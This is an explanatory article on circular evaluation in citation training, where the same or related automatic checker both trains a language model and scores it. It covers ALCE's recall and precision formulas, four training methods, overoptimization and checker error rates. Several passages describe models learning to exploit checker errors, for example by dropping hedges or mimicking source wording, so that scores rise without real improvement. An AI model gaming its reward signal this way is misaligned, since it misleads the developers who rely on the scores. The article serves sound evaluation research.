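# Circular evaluation of citation training: when the model that checks citations both trains and scores a system

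## How citations are scored and how the score becomes a training signal

Circular evaluation of citation training happens when researchers use an automatic checker to teach a language model to cite its sources, and then measure the improvement with the same checker or one that makes the same mistakes. The score may rise because the model cites better, or because it writes sentences that the checker rates more highly even though the sources support them no better. Researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

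These systems answer questions using documents found by a search step, and they cite the passage or passages behind each sentence so that readers can look up the claim. The cited passage may not support the claim, however. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 annotators audit four commercial search engines, including Bing Chat and perplexity.ai. On average, only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision). The figures describe products from early 2023, but both measures are still in common use.

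### What counts as support

Most later work builds on a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A sentence passes if an ordinary reader would agree with it after "According to the passage" is added to the front. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album to November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes because a reader can work out his age from the two dates, even though the paragraph never states it.

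The test does not check whether a claim is true. If a web page gives the wrong year for a battle and the model repeats that year and cites the page, the citation passes. Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as a separate measurement. The test also judges each sentence by its meaning in context. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked without knowing who he was and when, which human annotators work out from the rest of the conversation.

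Natural language inference, also known as textual entailment, can automate this test. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For citations, the passage is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news text reporting that the activist Phyllis Schlafly had died aged 92, and a summary that gives her age as 87. The text does not entail the summary, even though the rest of the summary is right. Contradiction and "neither" both count as no support, so in practice the three labels reduce to two. Any model used to decide whether a cited passage supports a sentence is an attribution checker, or checker for short.

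The best-known checker, TRUE, shares its name with an earlier study, in which Honovich and colleagues compared 12 automatic metrics on 11 datasets with human labels. One of the strongest metrics was the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, which they had fine-tuned on a single entailment dataset. The model now called TRUE is similar, but its Hugging Face model card, *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, lists six other training datasets in place of the original one. They include general sentence pairs, claims to check against Wikipedia, and pairs of sentences that share most of their words but not always their meaning. The model takes a premise and a hypothesis as one string of text and returns "1" for entailment or "0" for no entailment. It has no label for partial support, and its output includes no explanation.

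### ALCE and its two citation scores

TRUE became a standard through ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They took 1,000 questions from each of three existing sets:

- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, where a good answer covers several readings. Its passages come from Wikipedia.
- QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films in which a given actress appears. It also draws on Wikipedia, and each item in the list counts as a sentence.
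- ELI5 has "why" and "how" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with passages from a large crawl of the web.

ALCE requires a system to find 100-word passages, write an answer, and cite at most three passages per sentence. It scores the answer for fluency, for correctness against a reference answer, and for its citations. The fluency and correctness scores are needed because a poor answer can still get high citation scores. Gao and colleagues tested a system that copies the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result. On ASQA it scored 98.7% on both citation measures without any checker error, because the cited passage does support sentences copied from it. Its correctness score was 18.9, compared with 40.4 for ChatGPT.

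The citation scores need only one ingredient, the checker's verdict. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the checker finds that the text P supports the sentence s, and 0 if not. Let P be all the passages that s cites, joined into one text. Then:

recall(s) = 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(P, s) = 1; otherwise 0

An answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences. Precision concerns single citations. A citation to passage p counts if the sentence has support in the first place and, on top of that, either p supports the sentence alone or taking p away breaks the support:

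precision(p) = 1 if φ(P, s) = 1 and [φ(p, s) = 1 or φ(P without p, s) = 0]; otherwise 0

An answer's citation precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose a system answers a question about the Eiffel Tower in three sentences with four citations. The first sentence is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands 330 metres tall". It cites passage A, which gives only the year, and passage B, which gives only the height. The second sentence is "Gustave Eiffel's company designed and built the tower". It cites passage C, which contains the same information, and passage D, which is about the iron frame inside the Statue of Liberty. The third sentence is "Nearly seven million people visit the tower each year", and it has no citation.

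Assume that the checker makes no mistakes. A and B together support the first sentence, and C and D together support the second. The third scores zero for want of a citation, however true it may be. Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. For precision, each citation goes through the two conditions:

| Citation | Supports its sentence alone? | Does the sentence keep its support without it? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
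| A (year) | no | no | yes |
| B (height) | no | no | yes |
| C (builder) | yes | no | yes |
| D (Statue of Liberty) | no | yes | no |

Three of four citations count, so precision is 75%.

This rule can lower precision when an answer adds a useful source. Suppose the first sentence also cites a passage E, which gives the year 1889 just as A does. A does not support the sentence alone, and the other citations still support it without A because E supplies the year. The same is true of E, so only B and C count and precision falls to 2/5. The human version of the measure in Liu and colleagues avoids this because annotators could mark a citation as partial support, which earns credit when the citations jointly cover the sentence and none covers it alone. Under that rule A, B, C and E all count, and precision is 4/5. Gao and colleagues knew of the problem and tried prompting ChatGPT to recognise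 partial support, but the results were poor at the time.

The automatic scores also differ from human judgment in two ways that don't depend on how often the checker errs. First, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CiteEval* that ALCE passes each sentence to TRUE by itself, without the earlier sentence that shows what an "it" or a "he" refers to. Second, ALCE requires a citation on every sentence, including one that only restates the question or draws a conclusion from the lines before. When Xu and colleagues had annotators trace the statements in 1,200 model answers to their origins, 13% of the statements came from something other than the retrieved passages. A model under training can raise its recall on such sentences only by adding a citation that the checker accepts or by leaving the sentences out.

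### Four ways to train on the verdicts

A developer can also use these scores to decide which answers to train on, and there are four common ways to do so. In each formula below, x is the question with its retrieved passages and y is an answer.

Filtering is the simplest. A developer collects example answers, often from a stronger model, scores each with the checker, and throws out those below a threshold τ:

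keep (x, y) if score(y) ≥ τ

The model then trains on the remaining examples as usual, by learning to predict the next word. A 90% recall threshold would remove the Eiffel Tower answer. Honovich and colleagues proposed using entailment models to clean training data this way before ALCE existed.

Rejection sampling applies the same idea to the model's own output. The model writes n answers to one question, and the developer keeps the best:

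y* = the answer with the highest score(yₖ), for k = 1, …, n

The answer that the citation checker scores highest becomes a training example. A developer can also skip the training and show that answer to the user, as Gao and colleagues did when they sampled four answers per question and picked the one with the highest citation recall.

Direct preference optimization also uses the losers. The developer forms a preference pair from two answers to one question, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

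loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the same quantity for a copy of the model frozen before training, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely than they were at the start. The checker's scores determine which answer is y⁺ before the loss is computed, so the checker does not appear in the formula. The Eiffel Tower answer would be a natural y⁻, with a version that lacks the third sentence and the citation to D as its y⁺.

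Reinforcement learning turns the verdicts into a reward while the model is writing and revising its habits over many rounds. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, give +0.2 for each sentence that its citations support and −0.2 for each that they do not, and the same amounts for each citation that passes or fails the precision rule. Each reward lands on a definite token, the unit of text that the model produces one at a time: the last token of the sentence, or the closing bracket of the citation. For the token aₜ at position t, following the text gₜ, the reward is

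rₜ = (verdict rewards that land on t) − β log [π(aₜ|gₜ) / π₀(aₜ|gₜ)]

The subtracted term penalizes drifting from the starting model, to keep the text readable as the score rises. The Eiffel Tower answer earns a citation reward of 0.6: 0.2 for its sentences, of which two pass and one fails, and 0.4 for its citations, of which three pass and one fails. The trimmed version, with two supported sentences and three good citations, earns 1.0 but tells the reader less, so Huang and colleagues add a reward for correct content. When they removed that reward in one experiment, the model found a smaller share of the correct answers.

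The methods combine freely, and a single project may filter its data, sample from the resulting model and finish with reinforcement learning.

### Why a checker and not people

People could supply all of these verdicts, and sometimes do when measuring a finished system, but training needs so many that this is impractical. In one of their set-ups, Huang and colleagues drew 16 answers for each of 2,992 training questions, or 47,872 answers in total. Scoring the Eiffel Tower answer takes six verdicts, one for each of the two cited sentences and one for each of the four citations alone. The removal test adds none, because removing one of a sentence's two passages leaves the other, which has already been judged alone. At six verdicts per answer, a single round of sampling needs about 287,000 judgments. If each took a person one minute, at the 20 dollars an hour that Gao and colleagues report as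 average pay for their annotators, the bill would be around 96,000 dollars. Human scoring would be even harder in reinforcement learning, because the answers are generated during training and each update has to wait for their scores. Even TRUE was too slow for Huang and colleagues at that stage, so they used a smaller entailment model.

Besides saving money and time, a checker returns a verdict for every sentence and every citation. Training can therefore act on the one bad citation in an otherwise good answer, which a person's overall preference between two answers would obscure. A fixed checker also gives other laboratories the same score for the same text. Gao and colleagues built ALCE partly because earlier studies had relied on human evaluation, which they call expensive and hard to reproduce.

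Since then, developers have also used prompted language models as checkers, alongside entailment models. The developer gives a general model such as GPT-4o the passage, the sentence and written instructions, and asks for a label. The instructions can allow a third label for partial support, and the developer can change them without training a new model. Xu and colleagues compared a T5 entailment model of TRUE's size with several prompted checkers. They also built their own prompted checker, which takes as input the question, the whole answer and every retrieved passage, cited or not. They wanted the score to reflect more than whether a source supports the sentence. In their example, a film script correctly supports a sentence about inertia, but a physics book would have been a better source.

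Any of these models can serve as φ in the scores and in all four training methods. The older kind is still in use. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, trained on the same six datasets as TRUE, as its entailment baseline, but does not claim that the model is representative of entailment systems in general.

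## What makes an evaluation circular, and what does not

The training checker is the model whose verdicts are used to select, rank or reward answers during training. The scoring checker produces the published citation scores. Evaluation is circular when one model does both jobs, or when the two checkers are different models that share errors.

An error is any verdict that a careful human reader would reverse, whether the checker accepted an unsupported sentence or rejected a supported one. Two checkers will occasionally make the same error by chance. They share errors if the scoring checker is wrong more often on sentences the training checker got wrong than it is overall. Suppose a scoring checker gets 10% of all verdicts wrong, but 60% of the verdicts on unsupported sentences that the training checker accepted. If training produces more of those sentences, the scoring checker will miss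 most of them.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, give a formal version for machine translation, where developers also use automatic metrics both to tune systems and to score them. Normally a score is M(x, h(x), r): the metric M applied to a source text x, the system's translation h(x) and a reference translation r. If a metric M′ helped to shape the system, the score becomes

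M(x, h(x; M′), r)

They call this metric interference. M′ may be M itself, or another metric that correlates with M for reasons unrelated to quality.

The worry came up earlier in research on search engines. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) points out that a model able to judge which documents are relevant could also retrieve and rank them. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, argue that the two jobs are conceptually the same, since both involve predicting how relevant a passage is to a query. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) then listed circularity first in its catalogue of evaluation faults. According to the paper, circularity begins when an evaluator's output influences the design or training of a system, and developers can cause it unknowingly through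 their training data or shared methods. The paper's example is BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the query words they contain. If researchers defined BM25's top ten results as the relevant documents, BM25 would find ten out of ten, and nobody would accept the result.

### Degrees of overlap

Suppose a passage reports that a drug "may have lowered blood pressure in a small trial", and a model cites it for the sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure". A careful reader would say the passage does not support the sentence. If the training checker ignores hedges and accepts the citation, the model learns to leave hedges out. Whether this error lowers the model's score depends on how closely the scoring checker is related to the training checker.

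If the same model, with the same instructions and threshold, both trains and scores a system, the score provides no independent evidence of improvement. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one dated version of GPT-4o, with one grading template, for both the training reward and the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The judge compares each answer with a known correct one, which is easier than checking whether a passage supports a claim, but the paper still notes that weaker judges may accept long wrong answers and mislead the model in training. The paper scores a second benchmark with a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is better protection against circularity. Changing only the threshold would help little. If a checker gives the sentence about the drug a 95% probability of support, the sentence passes at thresholds of both 50% and 80%.

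Different models trained on the same data often learn the same shortcuts. If the people who labelled a dataset rarely marked a missing hedge as an error, every checker trained on it will see few examples of that error. Pombal and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one translation metric, BLEURT, to choose among candidate translations. A separate metric, COMET, also gave the chosen translations higher scores than its usual relationship with a simple character-matching metric would predict. The inflation was smaller than when they used COMET itself to choose. They attribute the shared inflation to the metrics' similar training data and architecture.

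Models from one family probably overlap in the same way. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, then scored them all with GPT-OSS-120B. The paper describes GPT-OSS-120B as an external grader, and it took no part in the training, but it is from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B. The scores are therefore more independent for the models trained with Qwen.

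If a large checker is too slow to use in training, a developer may distil it, which means training a small model to reproduce its verdicts. The developer then uses the small model to train the citation system and the large one to score it. The small model copies the large one's tendencies, including its treatment of hedges, and adds mistakes of its own, which are the only ones the scoring can reveal.

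Gao, Schulman and Hilton deliberately built much the same arrangement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and they trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences. When they optimized a language model against the proxies, the large model's score first rose and then fell, which exposed the proxies' errors. But the experiment could not expose the large model's own errors, meaning any gap between its labels and what people want, and they name this as the main limitation.

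The loosest overlap is between unrelated checkers that apply the same definition of support. Under ALCE's rules, for example, any checker judges each sentence out of context. Suppose an answer about Pierre Curie says "He won two Nobel Prizes" and cites a passage about Linus Pauling, who won two, while Curie won one. A checker given only the sentence and the passage can't determine who "he" is, so it will probably accept the citation, and a better model would have the same problem.

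In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found on seven benchmarks that what they showed a judge mattered more than which of three judges they used, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. In some experiments, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the material the answers had to respect. The system ended up worse than it started on instruction following and question answering, and the instruction-following result also held with a judge from a second family. All three work for one company, Hosho, and the paper is a preprint.

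A held-out checker is a scoring checker that played no part in training, data filtering, checkpoint choice or answer selection. The Curie example shows that its score can still be circular, because it can miss the same errors as the checker used in training.

### Choosing answers with the scoring checker

An evaluation can be circular even when nobody has trained the model on the checker's verdicts. This happens if the system uses the scoring checker to pick the best of several answers, or to delete every sentence the checker rejects. Pombal and colleagues call this direct interference, and they expect it to distort scores more than indirect interference, which works through training.

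In one experiment, a translation model produced 20 candidates for each English sentence and COMET chose the Chinese translation. The system's COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but its score on chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. The lower chrF score does not prove the translations got worse, because chrF is crude and earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen with the help of quality metrics. But it is hard to say how much of the COMET gain is real. Using language models as judges produced similar results. When Prometheus 2, a model built for grading, chose the translations from Chinese into English, its score for them rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while their COMET and chrF scores fell.

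*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried the same thing with citations. Its system, Crucible, writes reports with sources. One version checks each candidate sentence with the citation check from Auto-ARGUE, an automatic scorer for such reports, and discards those that fail. In one track of TREC 2025, an evaluation campaign for search and question-answering systems, this filter raised the share of supported citations from 0.83 to 0.99 according to Auto-ARGUE. In another track, where people judged the citations, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across methods. The tracks differ in task and scoring, so the gap between them doesn't measure inflation. The team also compared a filtered and an unfiltered report on one topic by hand. One member found the filtered citations more faithful, and the paper recommends the filter for future systems. The filter may well help readers, but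 Auto-ARGUE's scores can't show by how much.

### Faults that resemble circularity

Test-set contamination happens when a model has seen the test questions during training, and using new questions fixes it. An evaluation with new questions is still circular if the same checker both trains and scores the system.

Language models used as judges also tend to favour text like their own. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues list this bias separately, as "narcissism". TRUE can't have it because it writes no answers, but an evaluation that trains and scores with TRUE is still fully circular.

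Preference leakage is closer to circular evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for inflated scores that arise when the model that writes a student model's training examples is related to the model that later judges the student. The paper counts two models as related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if both belong to one family. The student learns the first model's style, format and wording, and the related judge gives higher scores for them.

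To measure the effect, they trained pairs of students, each on answers from a different large model, then had both large models judge the students against each other. They compared the win rate each judge gave its own student with the average of both judges' win rates for that student. With students built on Mistral-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave their own students win rates that were on average 23.6% above this shared average. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the difference was −0.1%. That could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that the two judges had similar preferences, which this comparison would not detect.

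Circular citation training introduces bias through the checking model's verdicts, whichever model wrote the text, rather than through the training text itself, as preference leakage does. A project can have both problems, for example if GPT-4o writes the training answers, filters them and scores the resulting system.

Circularity is a fault in measurement, while reward overoptimization is a fault in training, and either can occur without the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use "overoptimization" for optimizing against an imperfect reward model for so long that performance on the true objective gets worse. A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), describes it as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. A model may improve under moderate training even though its developers score it circularly, and developers can catch an overoptimized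 model by having human annotators score it. When both faults occur, the score can keep rising after the citations have started to get worse.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, uses "circularity" in a broader sense. Once researchers treat success on a benchmark as the capability itself, they design systems for the benchmark, and its definition gradually becomes the accepted meaning of the capability. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being good once people aim at it, because that law assumes a fixed target. In citation research, this would happen if "cites well" came to mean "passes ALCE's check", including its demand for a citation on every sentence. The essay is conceptual, and its worked example is a proposal for machines that learn autonomously. In the narrower sense of circular evaluation, the target is fixed: human judgment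 of whether the passage supports the sentence. The broader argument still matters because adding more checkers can't repair a bad definition of support. Even human annotators would repeat the Pierre Curie error if they saw only the sentence and its passage.

### The argument and its hard cases

The case against relying on a circular score has three premises:

1. The checker makes errors.
2. Training, or selection at test time, can produce more sentences that benefit from those errors.
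3. The score counts those sentences exactly as it would if the checker had judged them correctly.

A measured gain, meaning a rise in the scoring checker's figure, therefore does not by itself establish a real gain, meaning a rise in the share of sentences that careful human annotators find supported. The whole measured gain could still be real.

If the checker is perfect, the first premise is false, and the same checker can be used twice without a problem. But it would have to be perfect on the sentences the trained model writes, which may look quite different from those the checker was tested on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example involving answer length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, it learns to reward length, and optimization then pushes answers past the point where extra length helps. Even when a checker judges support perfectly, the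 answer can still be poor in other ways, as ALCE's sentence-copying system showed.

A checker that never accepts an unsupported sentence can still overstate how much a model has improved. Suppose it wrongly rejects supported sentences that paraphrase their source loosely. A model that learns to stay close to the source's wording will then score higher, even if it writes no more supported sentences than before.

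Random errors are less of a problem in training, because there is no pattern for the model to learn. Suppose the checker flips one verdict in ten, at random each time it runs. A real gain of 10 points then shows up as 8, so the circular score understates it. But a fixed checker such as TRUE normally gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same text, so if an answer is selected because the checker wrongly accepted it, the checker will normally accept it again when scoring. Suppose such a checker wrongly accepts one unsupported sentence in ten, and a system writes four unsupported versions of a sentence. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Selecting a version that passes at test time would therefore raise the score from 10% to 34%, even though none of the sentences is supported.

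Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive a general formula for selection under noise. Let X be an answer's true reward and Z independent noise, and let the proxy reward be X̂ = X + Z. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of an answer with proxy reward x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of an answer's apparent advantage that is real. If true reward and noise vary equally, it is one half. It is never negative, so under these assumptions a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected true reward. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, which this simple noise cannot fully explain. They attributed most of the fall to the proxies' failures on answers unlike those in their training data.

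Many papers test their systems on new questions but keep the checker used in training. New questions guard against memorized answers and remove any chance advantage tied to particular training sentences, but habits learned in training still carry over. A model that has learned to drop hedges in answers about medicine may also drop them in answers about history, and a checker that ignores hedges will accept those sentences too.

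Replacing the checker weakens the third premise, but only for errors that the new checker doesn't share. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested its evaluation method against Crucible and found that the method resisted circularity when it was grounded in source documents and used a different model family (Claude versus Llama). However, the tool generates the questions that a good report should answer and does not judge citations. The paper also credits the two safeguards together, so its result does not show that changing the model family alone is enough.

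### What the defence gets right

Optimizing a valid metric is ordinary practice. For example, engineers tune speech recognizers to make fewer word errors and then report the word error rate. But those errors are counted against transcripts written by people, so the recognizer does not score itself. An attribution checker deserves similar trust if its verdicts on the trained model's answers match those of careful readers.

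There is evidence that gains made with one automatic metric often also appear on other metrics. Pombal and colleagues trained small translation models on 80,000 examples, which they picked from a pool of 10 million either at random or with one of three metrics. Most metrics agreed that the filtered data produced better English-to-Chinese models than the random data. When the filter was a metric called CometKiwi, even the chrF score rose, from 24.4 to 26.6.

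*How2Everything* (2026) reports similar results for models trained by reinforcement learning to write how-to instructions. Its table compares the project's own judge with two outside judges:

| Model | Gain, own judge | Gain, GPT-5 | Gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 points | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 points | 8.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.6 points | 11.1 points | 6.8 points |

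Every gain remained under outside evaluation, but five of the six were smaller than under the project's judge. The comparison in points is rough because the judges also scored the untrained models differently.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a larger gain under an outside judge than under judges from the family used in the project. The project tuned an agent's instructions, not its weights. On 12 held-out tasks, the improvement was 0.129 under Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.069 under the project's judge family. One author also labelled 48 citation pairs without seeing the decisions of the project's relevance judge, and the judge was stricter in every case where they disagreed. Both results are useful evidence against inflation, but they come from only 12 tasks and one annotator with a stake in the result.

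Defenders can also argue that a circular score may still rank systems correctly, even if the numbers are too high. This holds if the errors raise every system's score by about the same amount, or if the real differences are large enough to outweigh the errors. In the translation experiment, models trained on filtered data mostly scored higher than those trained on random data, but on each of the three filtering metrics, the top model was the one trained on the data that metric had selected. When Clarke and Dietz tested search systems that used the evaluator as a component, the automatic ranking still agreed with the human one overall, though less closely than before, and the agreement turned negative among the top five. As they point out, a research paper usually has to show that its method beats the strongest existing systems, and a circular score is least reliable for those comparisons.

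## How a checker's errors turn into a measured gain

How much a circular score overstates an improvement depends on how often the checker errs and in which direction. Two rates describe these errors: the true acceptance rate (the share of supported sentences the checker accepts) and the false acceptance rate (the share of unsupported sentences it accepts). A single accuracy figure combines these rates, but benchmarks with human labels usually contain enough information to separate them.

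### How often checkers err

Gao and colleagues compared TRUE's verdicts with those of human annotators on answers to a sample of 100 questions from ASQA and ELI5. The answers came from ChatGPT, with and without best-of-four selection, and from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. TRUE's verdicts matched the annotators' 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% of the time for citation precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

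TRUE flagged 82.3% of the sentences with insufficient citations, and 84.2% of the sentences it flagged did have insufficient citations. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that TRUE accepted about 87% of supported sentences and about 18% of unsupported ones, in a sample where about 55% of sentences were supported. It misjudged 15 of every 100 sentences, accepting eight that were unsupported and rejecting seven that were supported. These errors nearly cancel, so TRUE's average score is within about a point of the human one. A developer therefore can't tell much from matching averages about what will happen when they select or train on the individual verdicts.

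TRUE did worse on single citations. Annotators agreed with only 66.1% of its "irrelevant" flags, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its inability to recognise partial support. The same arithmetic gives a true acceptance rate of about 79% for citations and a false acceptance rate of about 24%.

Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) studied partial support in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*. They used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from the 2023 audit of search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang. Annotators had marked 6,616 pairs as full support, 1,445 as partial support and 4,620 as no support. Zhang and colleagues scored the pairs with nine automatic metrics, including TRUE, which they call AutoAIS. They used the probability TRUE gives to the answer "1" as a graded score.

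The paper reports how often a metric ranks a better-supported pair above a worse-supported one when each is drawn at random. Guessing gives 50%. For TRUE the results were:

- 92.6% for full support against no support
- 82.3% for full support against partial support
- 73.9% for partial support against no support

TRUE had the best average of the nine, but it still ranked a partly supported statement above a fully supported one about 18% of the time. This matters for training because a model that adds one detail its source lacks has written a partly supported sentence. One limitation of the study is that the cited web pages were too long for most metrics, so the team cut them into chunks of up to 150 words and used text matching to decide which chunks held the annotators' evidence. Two prompted versions of GPT-3.5 scored barely above chance, but later language models do much better at this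 task.

Xu and colleagues applied a broader standard in 2025. Their annotators rated the citations for each statement from 1 to 5 and counted redundant citations and weak sources as faults. TRUE's recall verdicts correlated with these ratings at 0.409 for single statements and 0.223 for whole answers. A support check using GPT-4o reached 0.607 and 0.526, and the team's own checker reached 0.731 and 0.668.

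The ratings cover more than support, so TRUE's low figures do not mean that it misjudges support that often. The figure for whole answers is still a concern for training, because rejection sampling and preference pairs usually rank whole answers.

### Language models as checkers

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026), from a team at PricewaterhouseCoopers, tests eight prompted language models as citation judges. The team built one long document on 25 topics, from calculus to Antarctic penguins, and extracted 624 pairs of claims and citations. They had edited about 60% of the claims to introduce errors, using 19 strategies such as wrong dates, reversed causes and invented details. For example, one edited claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite. Each judge decided whether the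 source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

No judge was clearly best at assessing support. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of supported pairs a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping confidence intervals. Their agreement with the human-reviewed labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.580 to 0.701. But judges with similar F1 scores differed greatly in how often they wrongly rejected supported pairs. GPT-5.4-mini (F1 0.671) rejected 18.3% of them, while GPT-OSS-120B (F1 0.649) rejected 47.0%.

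Leung and colleagues show the false acceptance rates only in a chart, but their other numbers imply about 14% for GPT-5.4-mini and 2% for GPT-OSS-120B. In the labels, 18.4% of pairs passed. GPT-5.4-mini passed about 26%, eight points more, and GPT-OSS-120B passed about 12%, seven points fewer. On relevance, all eight judges were too strict, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of pairs, against 79.3% in the labels.

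Leung and colleagues conclude that judges mostly err by rejecting good citations. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, which made about 54 wrong rejections and 12 wrong acceptances. But GPT-5.4-mini made more wrong acceptances (about 71) than wrong rejections (about 21), because the benchmark has more than four times as many unsupported pairs as supported ones. A developer who used GPT-5.4-mini as a reward would get both kinds of error.

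To label the benchmark, six language models first judged every pair, and a human reviewer then checked their decisions and settled the 378 on which they disagreed. Because the reviewer could see the models' decisions, an error that all six made was more likely to survive than it would have been with blind annotation. The benchmark may therefore undercount the errors that language models share, which matter most for circular evaluation. Two of the eight tested judges were also among the six. On the disputed support decisions, each of the six matched the reviewer's label only 43% to 67% of the time.

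In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages from the SciFact dataset. The checkers included AttrScore-3B, a small model tuned to judge attribution, and DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model. The table lists their error rates alongside those for TRUE and the two language-model judges.

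| Checker | Source of the labels | Supported items accepted | Unsupported items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | Gao and colleagues | 87% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Leung and colleagues | 82% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Leung and colleagues | 53% | 2% |
| AttrScore-3B | Goo and colleagues | 90% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | Goo and colleagues | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | Goo and colleagues | 46% | 8% |
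| RAGAS | Goo and colleagues | 30% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | Goo and colleagues | 25% | 3% |

The rows come from different texts, so we can't use the table to rank checkers across benchmarks. Within SciFact, most of the variation reflects where each checker sets its threshold for calling a claim supported. Goo and colleagues found that AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones.

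Where a checker draws the line between supported and unsupported citations still has a large effect on published scores. When Goo and colleagues ran all five checkers on the same answers from AI systems that review scientific literature, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. Three of the checkers largely agreed on which citations had support but not on which lacked it. When one of the three flagged a citation as unsupported, another also flagged it only 27% to 30% of the time on average.

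### Breaking a measured gain into parts

Let q be the share of a system's sentences that have real support, t the checker's true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate. The checker's score is then

s = q·t + (1 − q)·f

Suppose 60% of sentences are supported by their citations, and the checker accepts 85% of supported sentences and 20% of unsupported ones. The score is then 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 59%, which is close to the true 60% even though 17% of the checker's verdicts are wrong.

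Because s is a weighted average of t and f, it can never exceed the larger of the two. In the study by Goo and colleagues, four of the five checkers accepted at most half of the supported claims in SciFact, so with those error rates none of the four could pass more than half of any set of citations. Yet they all passed at least about 82% of the citations in the literature reviews. If they ran with the same settings, they must have accepted a far larger share of supported citations there than of supported claims in SciFact. Both t and f can therefore change with the text being checked, so error rates measured on a benchmark may not apply to other text.

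Training changes the text. Write 0 for the system before training and 1 for the system after it, and let Δ stand for the change from 0 to 1. The measured gain splits exactly into three parts:

Δs = (t₀ − f₀)·Δq + q₁·Δt + (1 − q₁)·Δf

The term (t₀ − f₀)·Δq comes from real improvement, meaning that more sentences have support. The checker registers this improvement at its old error rates. A perfect checker has t₀ − f₀ = 1 and registers all of the improvement, while a checker with t₀ = 0.85 and f₀ = 0.20 registers 65% of it.

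The part q₁·Δt comes from supported sentences that the checker used to reject and now accepts. Zhang and colleagues describe one such rejection. The statement "Others believe that performance-enhancing drugs should be allowed in sports" cites a passage arguing that child athletes should be allowed to take "the same drugs" as professionals. Annotators judged the statement fully supported, but TRUE scored the pair 0.055, probably because the passage never names the drugs. A model that learns to stay closer to its sources' wording would gain points on sentences like this one.

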